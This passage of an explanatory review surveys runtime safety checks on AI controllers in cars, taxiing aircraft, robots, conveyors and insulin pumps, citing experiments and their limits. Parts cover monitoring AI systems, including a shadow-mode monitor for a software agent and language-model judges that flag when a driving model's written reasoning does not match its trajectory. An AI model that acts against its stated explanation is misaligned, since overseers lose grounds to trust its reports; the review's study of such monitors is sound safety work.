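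The replacement matters when, for example, a car starts to slow for a pedestrian but the operator overrides it and drives on. The driver behind had no reason to brake. A simulation that removed the override but kept that driver's recorded speed would show a collision that probably would not have happened.

More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts. The whole data set, which also included 65,000 driverless miles, had 18 real ones. Counting only real contacts would have missed most of the events. Operators usually took over for reasons unrelated to safety, so the 99.9 percent is not a false-alarm rate.

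Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. Their model gave each road user a single reaction, and a small change in that reaction can reverse the result. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 12 metres apart, and brake equally hard. With a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, the follower stops 1.5 metres short of the car ahead, but with a reaction time of one second, it hits that car. A simulation built from a car's own log also leaves out anything the car's sensors failed to detect.

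Expert reviewers can recognise hazards that neither the rule nor the simulator includes. In a large US field test of connected-vehicle warnings, which Salako and Muhammad cite as a precedent, analysts used synchronised video and vehicle data to sort cases into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and correct silences. But experts also have to imagine what a blocked action would have caused, and they are slow. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash reports from automated vehicles one by one to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They concluded that this method is unsustainable as fleets grow. Interventions are far more common than crashes, so reviewing each one would take even more work.

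*Silent running*, also called shadow mode, avoids much of the guesswork. The new check records its verdict on every proposal but cannot act on it, so the log shows what happened after the actions it would have blocked. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a trial with a software agent. On its first day, a monitor meant to detect fabricated text raised an alarm over star ratings, which are legitimately repetitive. The false alarm would have recurred daily, but the developers corrected the rule that day, and the monitor then ran in silent mode for 26 days without an alarm.

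Those 26 days are good evidence that the developers had fixed the false alarm, but little evidence that the monitor would catch a fault, because a monitor that had stopped working would also have raised no alarms. The developers relied on a separate offline test to check for missed faults, and in that test the defence caught all six planted faults.

During silent running on a physical machine, something else has to keep people safe, usually a human operator or the existing check. Whenever that protection intervenes, engineers again can't see what the original proposal would have led to. Silent running therefore works well for testing a stricter check, because the old check lets through the actions that the new one would block. It is much less useful for testing a more permissive check, because the old check keeps blocking the actions that the new one would allow. To test a more permissive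 check, engineers have to rely on simulation and experts, or on a test track. In a fully simulated world, software can avoid this problem by carrying out the action on a copy, inspecting the result and undoing it, as in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026).

### A revision can cause new errors

Tightening a check after reviewers find a missed hazard can go wrong. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI planner that decides to restart a stopped conveyor. The planner takes about a second to decide, and the command may then wait for someone to confirm it. If an operator pauses the line in the meantime to clear a jam, the command is still correctly formed but is now dangerous.

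In these experiments, a check that read a copy of the plant's state always missed some pauses, which arrived between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Moving the last check into the controller that holds the state closed this gap. In one design, each command carries the version number of the state the planner used, and the controller refuses the command if the state's version number has since changed.

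When the number changed with every update anywhere in the plant, the check refused up to 100 percent of valid commands. Tying the number only to the data the command relied on stopped unrelated updates from causing these refusals. Engineers who replayed only the missed pauses would have approved both versions. A useful replay library therefore contains ordinary cases as well as failures. In one experiment, D'Agati and colleagues ran every decision in a production log through every version of the check.

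Waymo adds each takeover to a library of scenarios for testing later software. Some cases should be withheld from developers, because software tuned to the whole library will pass those tests whether or not it works elsewhere. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn that training on safety validation data happens by accident even where everyone knows it is bad practice.

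After deploying a fix, engineers have to watch long enough to tell whether the error recurs. The school bus recall in Austin shows why this is necessary. If the shared map error caused 20 missed hazards per million actions, 150,000 actions without a recurrence would be reasonable evidence that the fix had removed it, provided that someone would notice every recurrence. If engineers can detect recurrences only through a random audit of 1 percent of actions, they need 15 million actions. A revised monitor is also partly a new system, and Salako and Muhammad limit their calculations to the period between significant software updates.

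### Connecting findings to the safety argument

Correcting one rule may leave a wider mistake in place, because the failure may have disproved something that engineers assumed elsewhere. A *safety case* records those assumptions. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) describes it as a formal explanation of how a company decided that its vehicle was safe enough to deploy, with the supporting evidence. In an example from Koopman (2021), the claim that a car avoids pedestrians rests on three narrower claims: that it detects them, steers around those it detects, and stops if it can't steer around them. Each needs evidence from tests, analysis or simulation.

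UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third edition, 2023), covers safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires *safety performance indicators*, each of which is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, a camera's 1 percent miss rate for pedestrians becomes an indicator only once someone has stated how many misses the rest of the car can tolerate. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that if the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs repair.

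The claim that the warehouse check stops 99 percent of unsafe actions depended on an assumption, perhaps never written down, that the map is always current. An audit of one collision with a pallet can expose that assumption. Engineers can then add an indicator for the share of commands issued when the map was more than 0.9 seconds old. The robots can measure this share continuously, and it may cross its threshold long before the next collision.

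A *leading indicator* warns of harm before it happens, whereas a *lagging indicator* counts harm that has already happened. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) reports that lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600.

Some violations can be detected only by combining data from a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident doesn't show that the fleet exceeds that rate. A fleet operating exactly at the allowed rate would have three or more incidents in that distance about 8 percent of the time, and five or more about 0.4 percent of the time.

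In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) give the example of a leading indicator for software that detects traffic cones. In tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In simulated driving, the indicator counts a violation whenever the share of nearby cones missed in a frame exceeds a threshold. If new results were added to the old totals, ten more misses in a row would reduce the success rate only from 95.7 to 95.3 percent, so the alarm would be slow. Their method instead raises confidence gradually while no violations occur and cuts it immediately when one does. They chose responsiveness over exact probability, so the result is more useful as an alarm than as an estimate of risk.

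When an indicator crosses its threshold, a company might slow its vehicles, keep them out of certain areas or ground the fleet. Ratiu and colleagues note that this could fail because the response may come too late, or because a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. They suggest monitoring the indicators too. If a crash occurs and no indicator lower in the safety case had crossed its threshold, the set of indicators has a gap. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, link indicators to the risk model for an aircraft that taxis by itself, so that new measurements also revise the estimated risk.

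### Where the effort should go

Engineers disagree about how to divide time and money between preventing failures before release and finding them afterwards, though they all want some of both.

Prevention matters because people are exposed to hazards that monitoring has not yet found, and a fix made after the first death comes too late for the person who died. Operating experience is also weak support for very strong safety claims. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* gives the example of commercial aviation, where the target was an accident probability of one in a billion per hour. The limited flying done before certification added almost nothing to engineers' confidence that an aircraft met this target, so that confidence had to come from the design and its analysis. The contributor thought that this evidence could not support the claim either, which weakens the case for relying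 on prevention alone.

Koopman and Wagner argue for monitoring because some hazards will escape any affordable test. They imagine a developer who records 100 million miles of driving and uses the records to simulate many more. A hazard that arises on average once per 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of being absent from those records. If there are 50 such hazards, about 18 will be absent, and one of those 18 will occur every 5 or 6 million miles. Even if only one occurrence in ten killed someone, the absent hazards alone would cause more deaths per mile than human drivers do. Simulating more miles would not help much, because the simulations draw on the same records.

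Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that adopting autonomous vehicles slowly means losing tens of thousands of lives each year that they could save. This is a strong reason to expand a system that has already been shown to be safer than human drivers. For a new system, the argument relies on a safety advantage that the developer still has to demonstrate.

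Koopman and Wagner present monitoring as an addition to work before release, not a substitute for it. They reject both setting low initial standards on the promise of later updates and waiting for crashes to accumulate before acting. Their approach depends on near misses being much more common than losses, so that engineers can correct causes before many people are hurt.

The balance should therefore depend on whether a hazard is likely to give warning. Robots with an outdated map will probably brake hard or bump into pallets many times before they injure anyone, so monitoring has a fair chance of finding the error first. A fault that made an insulin pump empty its reservoir into a patient might give no warning, so engineers have to rule it out before the pump is sold.

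## Experiments with checks on vehicles, aircraft and robots

Engineers can study a check before release by letting an AI controller fail in a simulator or on a machine that can do little damage. They can run the same trip with and without the check to see what a blocked action would have led to, which reviewers of a deployed system's log can only guess.

### Checks in simulated traffic and flight

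Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, applied the Simplex design to a neural network that had learned by trial and error to change lanes. The fallback in their system, Simplex-Drive, avoids velocities that would lead to a collision. In simulated dense traffic, the car always stayed safe with no loss of performance, even when the network led it away from a safe state.

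Engineers can also let a computer learn when to switch from the main controller to the fallback. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a learned switching rule consistently did better than a hand-made one in a high-fidelity flight simulator. The fallback in these tests never returned control, so even a false alarm took the main controller out of use for the rest of the flight. However, a learned rule is harder to verify than the simple monitor that Simplex normally relies on.

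### Comparing a model's trajectory with its explanation

Some newer controllers are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and text into movements. A few also output their reasoning as text. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested in *Drive the Thoughts* whether a monitor could use that text as a specification. Such a monitor would flag an error if, for example, the model wrote that it would change lanes but its trajectory turned into the kerb.

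Researchers studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia that produces a short explanation and a 6.4-second trajectory. They ran it in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, collected 150 explanations with their trajectories, and labelled them by hand. A third of the explanations were unusable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. One described a car in the next lane as directly ahead. The explanations were usable for 61 of 75 lane-keeping decisions but only 16 of 42 lane changes.

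Of the 100 usable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, but a poor reason on its own to stop a car. Even a monitor that found every mismatch would catch seven of the nine unsafe trajectories and raise 19 false alarms.

Yu and colleagues' monitors were less accurate than that. They used language models as judges, and the models had trouble distinguishing a lane change from an ordinary bend when given only coordinates. Also giving the models the trajectory's position relative to the lane raised the monitors' F1 scores from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mismatches found. If both shares were 0.82, nearly one in five alarms would be false and the monitor would miss nearly one in five mismatches.

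People had to identify the unusable explanations by hand. A deployed monitor would need to do this automatically, because a trajectory can match a wrong explanation. Yu and colleagues also cite results from the VLADriveBench benchmark, which show that Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning influences its driving but that another model's reasoning does not.

A check can compare several possible movements of a robot arm before one begins. Yu and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a simulator predicted the outcome of each candidate sequence of movements, and a vision-language model picked one that fitted the written plan. This made the robot more robust at tabletop tasks. Monitors that predict failure during a task may raise the alarm too late, as they often did in *RESCUE*.

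Other robots use a language model as a planner to turn an instruction into steps that other software carries out. Some designs check these plans against a fixed list of what the robot can do. D'Agati and colleagues point out that this does not include rechecking the surroundings for changes before a step begins.

### Taxiing with a badly trained network

Experimenters can cause errors in an AI controller instead of waiting for them to occur. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration at Collins Aerospace in which engineers deliberately trained a neural network badly. The network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centreline. Engineers trained one version only on morning images and tested it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. According to the website of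 the Assured Autonomy research programme, the system was based on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

Three monitors made their own estimates of the aircraft's position, using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The system relied on the monitor with the highest confidence, and could slow or stop the aircraft. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. The monitors kept the aircraft safe in the cases shown, but the presentation does not report the number of runs or the rate of false alarms.

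Cofer also asks whether engineers can build a monitor that is simpler to verify than the network it checks. They could for taxiing, because satellite navigation provides the same information, but a network that recognises pedestrians has no such easy substitute.

He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, studied the same task in a flight simulator. Their network was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. It performed best around noon, but after 2 p.m. the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway and the system effectively stopped working. They therefore set the monitor to allow taxiing only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m.

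The researchers also blocked parts of the image to imitate dirt on the lens. One network performed well overall but failed when the dirt covered certain spots. When the monitor detects dirt in those spots, it switches to a second network that performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. These tests show how to derive a monitor's rules from experiments, but the paper does not report how often the finished monitor prevented a failure or raised a false alarm.

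### Safe driving that fails the mission

A car can avoid every collision and still fail at its task. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal within a fuel budget. They made the planner issue faulty commands that skipped a checkpoint, led into a restricted zone or used too much fuel. They compared five checks with no check, in 108 runs each.

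| Check | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-zone violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety, predicted ahead | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Collision avoidance (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Driving safety (Simplex) | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Driving safety and mission rules, predicted ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

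The three checks that covered only driving safety, one of them adapted from Simplex-Drive, inevitably detected no mission faults because they did not take checkpoints, zones or fuel into account. Of the two checks that did, the one that used only the current state detected 41 percent of the faults but saved no missions, because it often intervened too late. The one that looked ahead raised the completion rate from 44 to 73 percent, each figure with a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, and took only 0.08 milliseconds per step.

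When the check looked one or two steps ahead, the system completed only 52 and 54 percent of missions and started the fallback 15 to 17 times per run. With four or more steps, it completed 72 or 73 percent and started the fallback about five times per run.

On trips without faults, the four-step version rejected 8 percent of acceptable commands and the eight-step version 2 percent. Tsai and Hariri recommend four steps, although eight looks better on these figures. The difference may well be due to chance. The completion rates in this test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each version made only about six trips.

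The main planner used hand-written rules, so the faults did not come from an AI system. In a smaller test, with 36 runs per set-up, a neural network trained to drive on highways issued the commands instead. It completed 28 percent of missions without a check, 25 percent with the Simplex check and 75 percent with the new one.

The new check's remaining failures were mostly due to its fallback, which kept the car in its lane and slowed it down. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed runs. In all of them, the fallback had started but could not prevent the mission from failing, and 24 involved a breach of driving safety. Most of the 30 runs were in dense traffic, which left the car little room to recover.

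One remedy is to request a better command before starting the fallback. In the car design by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer can send the AI controller the limits its proposal broke and then test a revised proposal. It overrides the controller only if the revision fails too. This helps only if there is time for a second proposal.

### Restarting a conveyor that someone has paused

D'Agati and colleagues measured how often a restart command takes effect after someone has paused the conveyor described earlier. In each trial, software submitted a command to restart the line, and an operator's pause followed within 200 milliseconds. A script supplied the commands, so no AI model took part. An emulated industrial controller held the true state of the line, ran a control cycle every 10 milliseconds, and sent copies of the state to the software that checked commands.

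When only the copy was checked, 567 of 1,100 restart commands took effect on a paused line. When the controller made the last check itself, none did, and every valid command in the control trials still went ahead. In a repeat of the test on OpenPLC, open-source software for controlling industrial machines, about one command in six took effect on a paused line without the controller's own check, and none of 180 did with it.

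The operator then paused the line and resumed it before the command took effect. A simple check inside the controller found the line running and allowed 285 of 1,000 such commands. This could be dangerous if, for example, someone had opened a guard door during the pause to clear a jam. A check that compared version numbers refused them all, because the number had changed since the planner read it.

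When the whole plant shared one version number, the check rejected 12 percent of valid commands if unrelated data changed 20 times a second, and 64 percent if it changed 100 times a second. The remedy described earlier was to tie the version number to the data that the command used. This worked for on-off states but not for a constantly changing pressure reading. In a replay of readings from a hydraulic test rig, the check rejected 37 percent of commands that only required the pressure to stay below a limit, although the pressure never reached it.

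These false alarms disappeared when the number changed only if the pressure crossed the limit. But the software then had to re-evaluate each such condition whenever its data changed. An update took about 2 milliseconds with 10 conditions and about 200 milliseconds with 10,000, during which the check used old data.

A check that wrongly refused a stop command could leave a machine running, so D'Agati and colleagues let supervisory stops through without these tests. They also used each stop to cancel earlier commands for the same machine, which reduced the number of restart commands sent after the stop from 238 of 330 to none. Emergency stops use a separate safety system and never pass through this software.

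As the paper points out, the zeros in these results mostly confirm that the software works as designed. A controller that refuses every command with an old version number cannot carry one out. The 567 failures are a real measurement, but the total depends on when the experimenters scheduled the pauses. The check on the copy missed at least half of the pauses that came 6 to 16 milliseconds after the command, while much earlier or later pauses did little harm.

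To estimate how often the problem arises in practice, the researchers examined a workshop's production log. If decisions were spread evenly over the time when machines stood idle, the situation changed within a minute for 0.13 percent of them and within an hour for 5 percent. If each decision came just as a machine became idle, those figures rose to 14 and 43 percent. The rates may differ in other workshops, but the log suggests that these checks matter most for commands that wait a long time or that planners issue at busy moments.

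### A pendulum and a rover

Trials on hardware include friction, delays and sensor noise that a simulator may leave out. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, researchers at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa tested Simplex on two machines with neural-network controllers. Each machine used a single circuit board to run two isolated virtual computers. One ran the neural network under ordinary Linux. The other ran the monitor and the fallback and controlled the motors, so that a crash or cyberattack on the Linux side would not reach them.

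The first machine was a pendulum that has to balance upright on a motorised arm. A small neural network, trained in simulation, set the motor's voltage every 4 milliseconds. The monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pendulum and arm:

*s* = **x**ᵀ*P***x**

where **x** lists those angles and speeds as deviations from the balanced position, and *P* is a matrix that the researchers calculated in advance. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced. As long as it is below 1, the fallback, a conventional controller, should be able to restore the balance. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it is below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching.

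When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which rebalanced the pendulum, and the network then took over again.

A full Simplex guarantee requires the monitor to test the predicted next state, but the researchers skipped this test to save computing time. They relied instead on a cautious estimate of the recoverable states and never saw a command put the pendulum into an unrecoverable state. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. The monitor also checks for late commands, so a missed deadline can trigger the fallback.

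The other machine was a small four-wheeled rover on a 20-metre course through the laboratory's corridors. Its network steered using three distances measured by lidar. As an obstacle got closer, the check limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. In normal driving only the stop could have any effect, because the network never commanded more than 1 m/s.

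The researchers therefore created more dangerous situations. They drove the rover towards a wall at about 3 m/s, and the check slowed it enough to avoid a collision. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the check triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. In a simulated cyberattack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more than usual, but the check limited its speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop.

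The researchers recorded no false alarms and no missed hazards, but they do not say how many safety trials they ran, and they did not repeat them with the check switched off. They kept the side safety margins small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. The lack of false alarms therefore came partly from giving the sides less protection. The network and the check also used the same lidar, so a lidar fault could cause errors in both.

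### From chosen faults to real ones

In a fault-injection experiment, the experimenter decides how often faults occur, which can make a check look more useful than it would be in service. The check by Tsai and Hariri saved 29 of every 100 missions that had a fault. If only one mission in 1,000 had a fault, it would save about 0.3 missions per 1,000. If its false alarms spoiled just one of the other 999, the check would reduce the number of missions completed. It might still be worth having if the missions it saved would otherwise have ended in serious harm, which the completion rate does not measure.

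Experimenters also tend to choose faults that the check can detect. The rover's check measures distance, and the researchers tested it with a wall and a cardboard box, which lidar detects well. A glass door would have been a harder test. In the highway simulator, the faults changed only the planner's commands, not the check's information about the road. A check on the warehouse robot would pass this kind of test even if it relied on an old map, because the simulated map would always show the pallet.

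Estimating how often rare events occur takes far more runs than any of these experiments had. D'Agati and colleagues found no failures in 1,100 trials, which shows with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate under those conditions was below 0.35 percent. A robot that makes ten proposals a second makes 1,100 in less than two minutes. Each of He and Schumann's simulated taxi runs took about three minutes. To show that fewer than one run in a million fails, they would need about three million runs without a failure, which would take one simulator 17 years.

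He and Schumann use a statistical model to choose conditions near the boundary between success and failure, so that they learn more from each run. This method is good at finding weaknesses, but it deliberately picks difficult cases, so the share of runs that fail is not an estimate of how often the aircraft would fail in service. It also searches only the conditions built into the simulator.

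## Experiments with checks on drug dosing

Researchers cannot give a patient an overdose to test an insulin pump's safety check, so experiments on dosing rely on simulated patients, short supervised trials and written test questions. Much of this work concerns insulin, because the dose changes many times a day and the margin for error is small.

### Insulin that is still acting

*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes two delays that an automated insulin system has to handle. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, where changes lag behind those in the blood. Rapid-acting insulin then takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to reach its peak. An algorithm that adjusts delivery every five minutes will make at least a dozen more decisions before the first one has its full effect.

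*Insulin on board* is insulin from earlier doses that is still acting. A dose calculator has to subtract it:

dose = carbohydrate/*c* + (glucose − target)/*s* − insulin on board

Here *c* is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and *s* is how far one unit lowers glucose. Suppose someone is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, with a glucose of 220 mg/dL and a target of 120. One unit covers 10 grams or lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and 3 units are still on board. The dose is

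60/10 + (220 − 120)/50 − 3 = 6 + 2 − 3 = 5 units

A calculator that left out the last term would recommend 8 units, a mistake doctors call insulin stacking. The extra 3 units could lower glucose by another 150 mg/dL, more than the target of 120 itself. Unless the person ate about 30 grams more carbohydrate, they could lose consciousness or have a seizure.

A check that capped each dose at 10 units would allow the 8-unit overdose. Lowering the cap to 7 units would block it, but would also block an 8-unit dose on a day when the person had no insulin on board and 8 units was correct. Any fixed cap would either allow the dose in both cases or block it in both.

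The Simplex test described earlier can, because it predicts where glucose will end up. With these figures, each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 5 mg/dL, so once the meal and all the insulin have acted, a dose of *u* units leaves glucose at

220 + 5 × 60 − 50(*u* + 3)

If the check requires this to be at least 70 mg/dL, it allows up to 6 units, so it passes the correct dose of 5 units and rejects 8.

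This check depends on accurate estimates. If one unit actually lowers this person's glucose by 60 mg/dL, the approved 5 units would take it down to 40. The system also has to estimate the insulin on board, because it has no sensor for it. A simple calculator might treat insulin as acting evenly over four hours, so that 6 units taken two hours ago leave 3. If the insulin actually lasts five hours, 3.6 units remain. And if the person injected those 6 units with a pen that does not report to the pump, the calculator will count no insulin on board and recommend 8 units. The check will miss this error if it uses the same record.

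### Dose limits in simulated patients

*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested a check based only on the size of the dose. In the paper's system, a neural network predicts glucose from past readings and doses. A planner compares many possible sequences of doses for the next hour and picks the one with the best predicted result.

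A "Safety Layer" then moves the first dose to the nearest value within fixed limits (the projection described earlier). Each five-minute dose must be between 0 and 3 units and within 0.75 units of the previous one. The layer logs every change it makes so an auditor can reproduce it.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on 10 virtual patients with three random seeds each, first under normal conditions and then with four kinds of disturbance. The table gives the share of time patients spent in the target range (70 to 180 mg/dL) and below it. The last column shows the average for the worst-off fifth of patients, which is two of the 10.

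| Condition | In range, average | Below range, average | Below range, worst-off patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77.6% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| Random errors in the delivered dose | 72.6% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Random errors in sensor readings | 77.6% | 6.8% | 30.5% |
| 5% of sensor readings missing | 72.3% | 9.2% | 37.4% |
| Doses delayed by five minutes | 72.7% | 8.6% | 34.0% |

Under normal conditions, patients spent an average of 3.8 percent of the time with low glucose, which meets the usual clinical target of less than 4 percent, or about an hour a day. The two worst-off patients spent more than two and a half hours a day with low glucose. When 5 percent of readings were missing, or about 14 a day, they spent nine hours a day with low glucose.

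If the averages give each patient equal weight, the other eight patients were below range about 2 percent of the time with or without missing readings. Two patients therefore accounted for nearly all the extra time below range that missing readings caused.

The figures for the worst-off patients are rough. Each is based on only two simulated patients, and elsewhere the paper gives 7.3 percent instead of 11.0 percent for what appears to be the same measure.

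### Why permitted doses can still cause harm

The limits allow very large amounts of insulin. Starting from zero, the system may deliver consecutive doses of 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 units, a total of 7.5 units. For the person in the earlier example, that is enough to lower glucose by 375 mg/dL. If the system continued at the maximum, it would deliver 31.5 units within an hour, while the virtual patients received an average of about 46 units a day. All of these doses would pass the check, because it has no term for insulin on board. The planner's network does receive past doses as input, so the system relies on that network, which is harder to verify than the check, to avoid an overdose.

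As written, the limit on changes applies to decreases as well as increases, so the check can deliver more insulin than the planner proposes. If the last dose was 3 units and the planner proposes to stop because glucose is falling fast, the layer must deliver 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75 units before it reaches zero. Those 4.5 units could lower glucose by another 225 mg/dL. This would matter only after unusually large doses, because the system could stop at once from the simulation's average dose of about 0.16 units. Engineers could remove the problem by limiting only increases.

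In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the layer changed every proposed dose, by an average of 1.665 units, about ten times the average dose delivered. They suggest that the limits may have been too tight, the planner too aggressive, or both. Another likely reason is that the planner applies the limits to each candidate before scoring it. A proposal far outside the limits then gets the same score as one on the edge, so nothing pushes the planner's proposals back within the limits.

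If every entry in a log is an intervention, the log is of little use to an auditor because it does not single out the dangerous doses. Such constant intervention also means that the layer was acting as part of the controller, not as a guard against occasional errors.

The most convincing evidence that dose limits are not enough comes from other controllers that used the same layer. One of them, which learned by trial and error with a standard method called TD3, gave only doses within the limits, yet its patients were below range 35 percent of the time according to one figure in the paper and 24 percent according to another.

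Changing the planner's goal reduced the time patients spent below range, even though the limits stayed the same. When the planner minimised only the average predicted cost, patients were below range 6.1 percent of the time, and the worst-off patients 18.4 percent. In the full version, the planner simulated each sequence of doses under 12 random disturbances and gave extra weight to the worst fifth of outcomes. It also penalised sequences for which its models' predictions differed. These changes brought the figures down to 3.8 and 11.0 percent.

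Limits that suit one patient may be too loose for another. If a unit of insulin lowers one patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL and another's by 100, a 3-unit dose lowers the second patient's glucose twice as much. In a larger test with 30 virtual patients, glucose was below range 5.8 percent of the time in adolescents and 3.7 percent in adults. When Zhang and colleagues set the limits according to each patient's insulin sensitivity, the layer changed 72 percent of doses instead of all of them, and time below range fell from 3.8 to 3.2 percent.

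Delay also had an effect when the patient did not announce a meal. After an unannounced 90-gram meal, glucose peaked at 324 mg/dL, but time below range rose too, from 3.8 to 6.9 percent. A controller that detects a meal only from rising glucose has to dose late, and the insulin may still be acting after the body has absorbed the food.

Predictions also became less reliable when meals were unannounced. The system's conformal ranges were meant to contain 90 percent of glucose values but contained 87.2 percent, and their average width was 62 mg/dL. A range that wide centred on 100 mg/dL extends from 69 to 131, so a monitor that stopped insulin whenever the range included a low value would stop it very often.

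### A check that uses the glucose trend

Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, tested a check that adjusts the dose according to glucose. Their controller, a neural network trained by trial and error, proposes a dose every three minutes from the past hour's readings. A separate module multiplies the dose by

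(*g*/112.5) × (*g*/*g*′)²

where *g* is the latest reading, *g*′ is the one before it, and 112.5 mg/dL is the ideal level. The module reduces doses at night and stops insulin when glucose is below 80.

This check reacts after glucose has begun to fall, but it does not account for insulin on board. If glucose is steady at 220 mg/dL, the module nearly doubles the proposed dose whether the patient has 3 units on board or none.

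The results were nevertheless very good. Over ten simulated days for each of 30 virtual patients, the median time in range was 87 percent, the median time below range was 0.75 percent, and glucose never fell below 50. The controller's doses were small, at most 0.52 units. Each patient's controller was trained on that patient alone for more than 4,000 simulated days. Training on a real person for that long would take over ten years and expose them to many dangerous errors.

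Zhao, Chaw and colleagues compared their system with other controllers, one of which spent 2.9 percent of the time below range even though it received meal information in advance. That comparison tests the whole system, so to measure what the safety module contributes, they would have to run the same controller with the module switched off.

### Neural networks that dose real patients

The first neural network to deliver insulin automatically in a clinical trial was a copy of an existing algorithm. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes the trial of this "neural-net artificial pancreas", in which 15 adults with type 1 diabetes used the network for 20 hours at a hotel and the original algorithm for another 20. Their glucose was in range 86 percent of the time with the network and 87 percent with the original. The network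 needed about a sixth of the computation, which makes it easier to run on a small pump.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026), a review of seven randomised trials, gives more detail. The researchers trained the network on about 4.5 million simulated days of the original algorithm's decisions. Time below range was 1.9 percent with the network and 1.8 percent with the original. During the trial, both algorithms also ran in the background on identical inputs, and their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour.

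The background comparison is more informative about the network than the glucose results are, because 15 people have few dangerous lows in 20 hours, while the comparison covers thousands of doses. However, a network that copies an algorithm also copies its mistakes, so the comparison would not reveal an error in the original algorithm's dose.

AIDANET, a related system, doses insulin without the user having to announce meals. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a pilot in which six adults spent seven days on AIDANET and seven on their usual treatment. Average time in range was 66.4 percent with AIDANET and 63.3 percent with usual treatment, and time below range was 1.6 and 0.9 percent, respectively. The trial was too small to show whether either difference was real.

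Nobody had a serious adverse event, but the system was used for only 42 person-days, so the true rate could still be as high as one event per person every two weeks.

Rodrigues and colleagues add that the researchers compared AIDANET's doses with those of an earlier version of the algorithm. In 99 percent of cases the two doses were within 0.032 units of each other, and they never differed when glucose was below 70. If the system gives a dose every five minutes, the remaining 1 percent comes to about three doses a day. The comparison does not limit how much those doses could differ, so an auditor would want to check each one.

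The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry *Fully Closed Loop At Home (FCL@Home)* describes a larger AIDANET trial that aimed to recruit 36 people at three sites. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* reports that participants aged 14 to 60 used the system for five days under supervision and then for a week at home. Their time in range rose by about 6 percentage points compared with their usual care.

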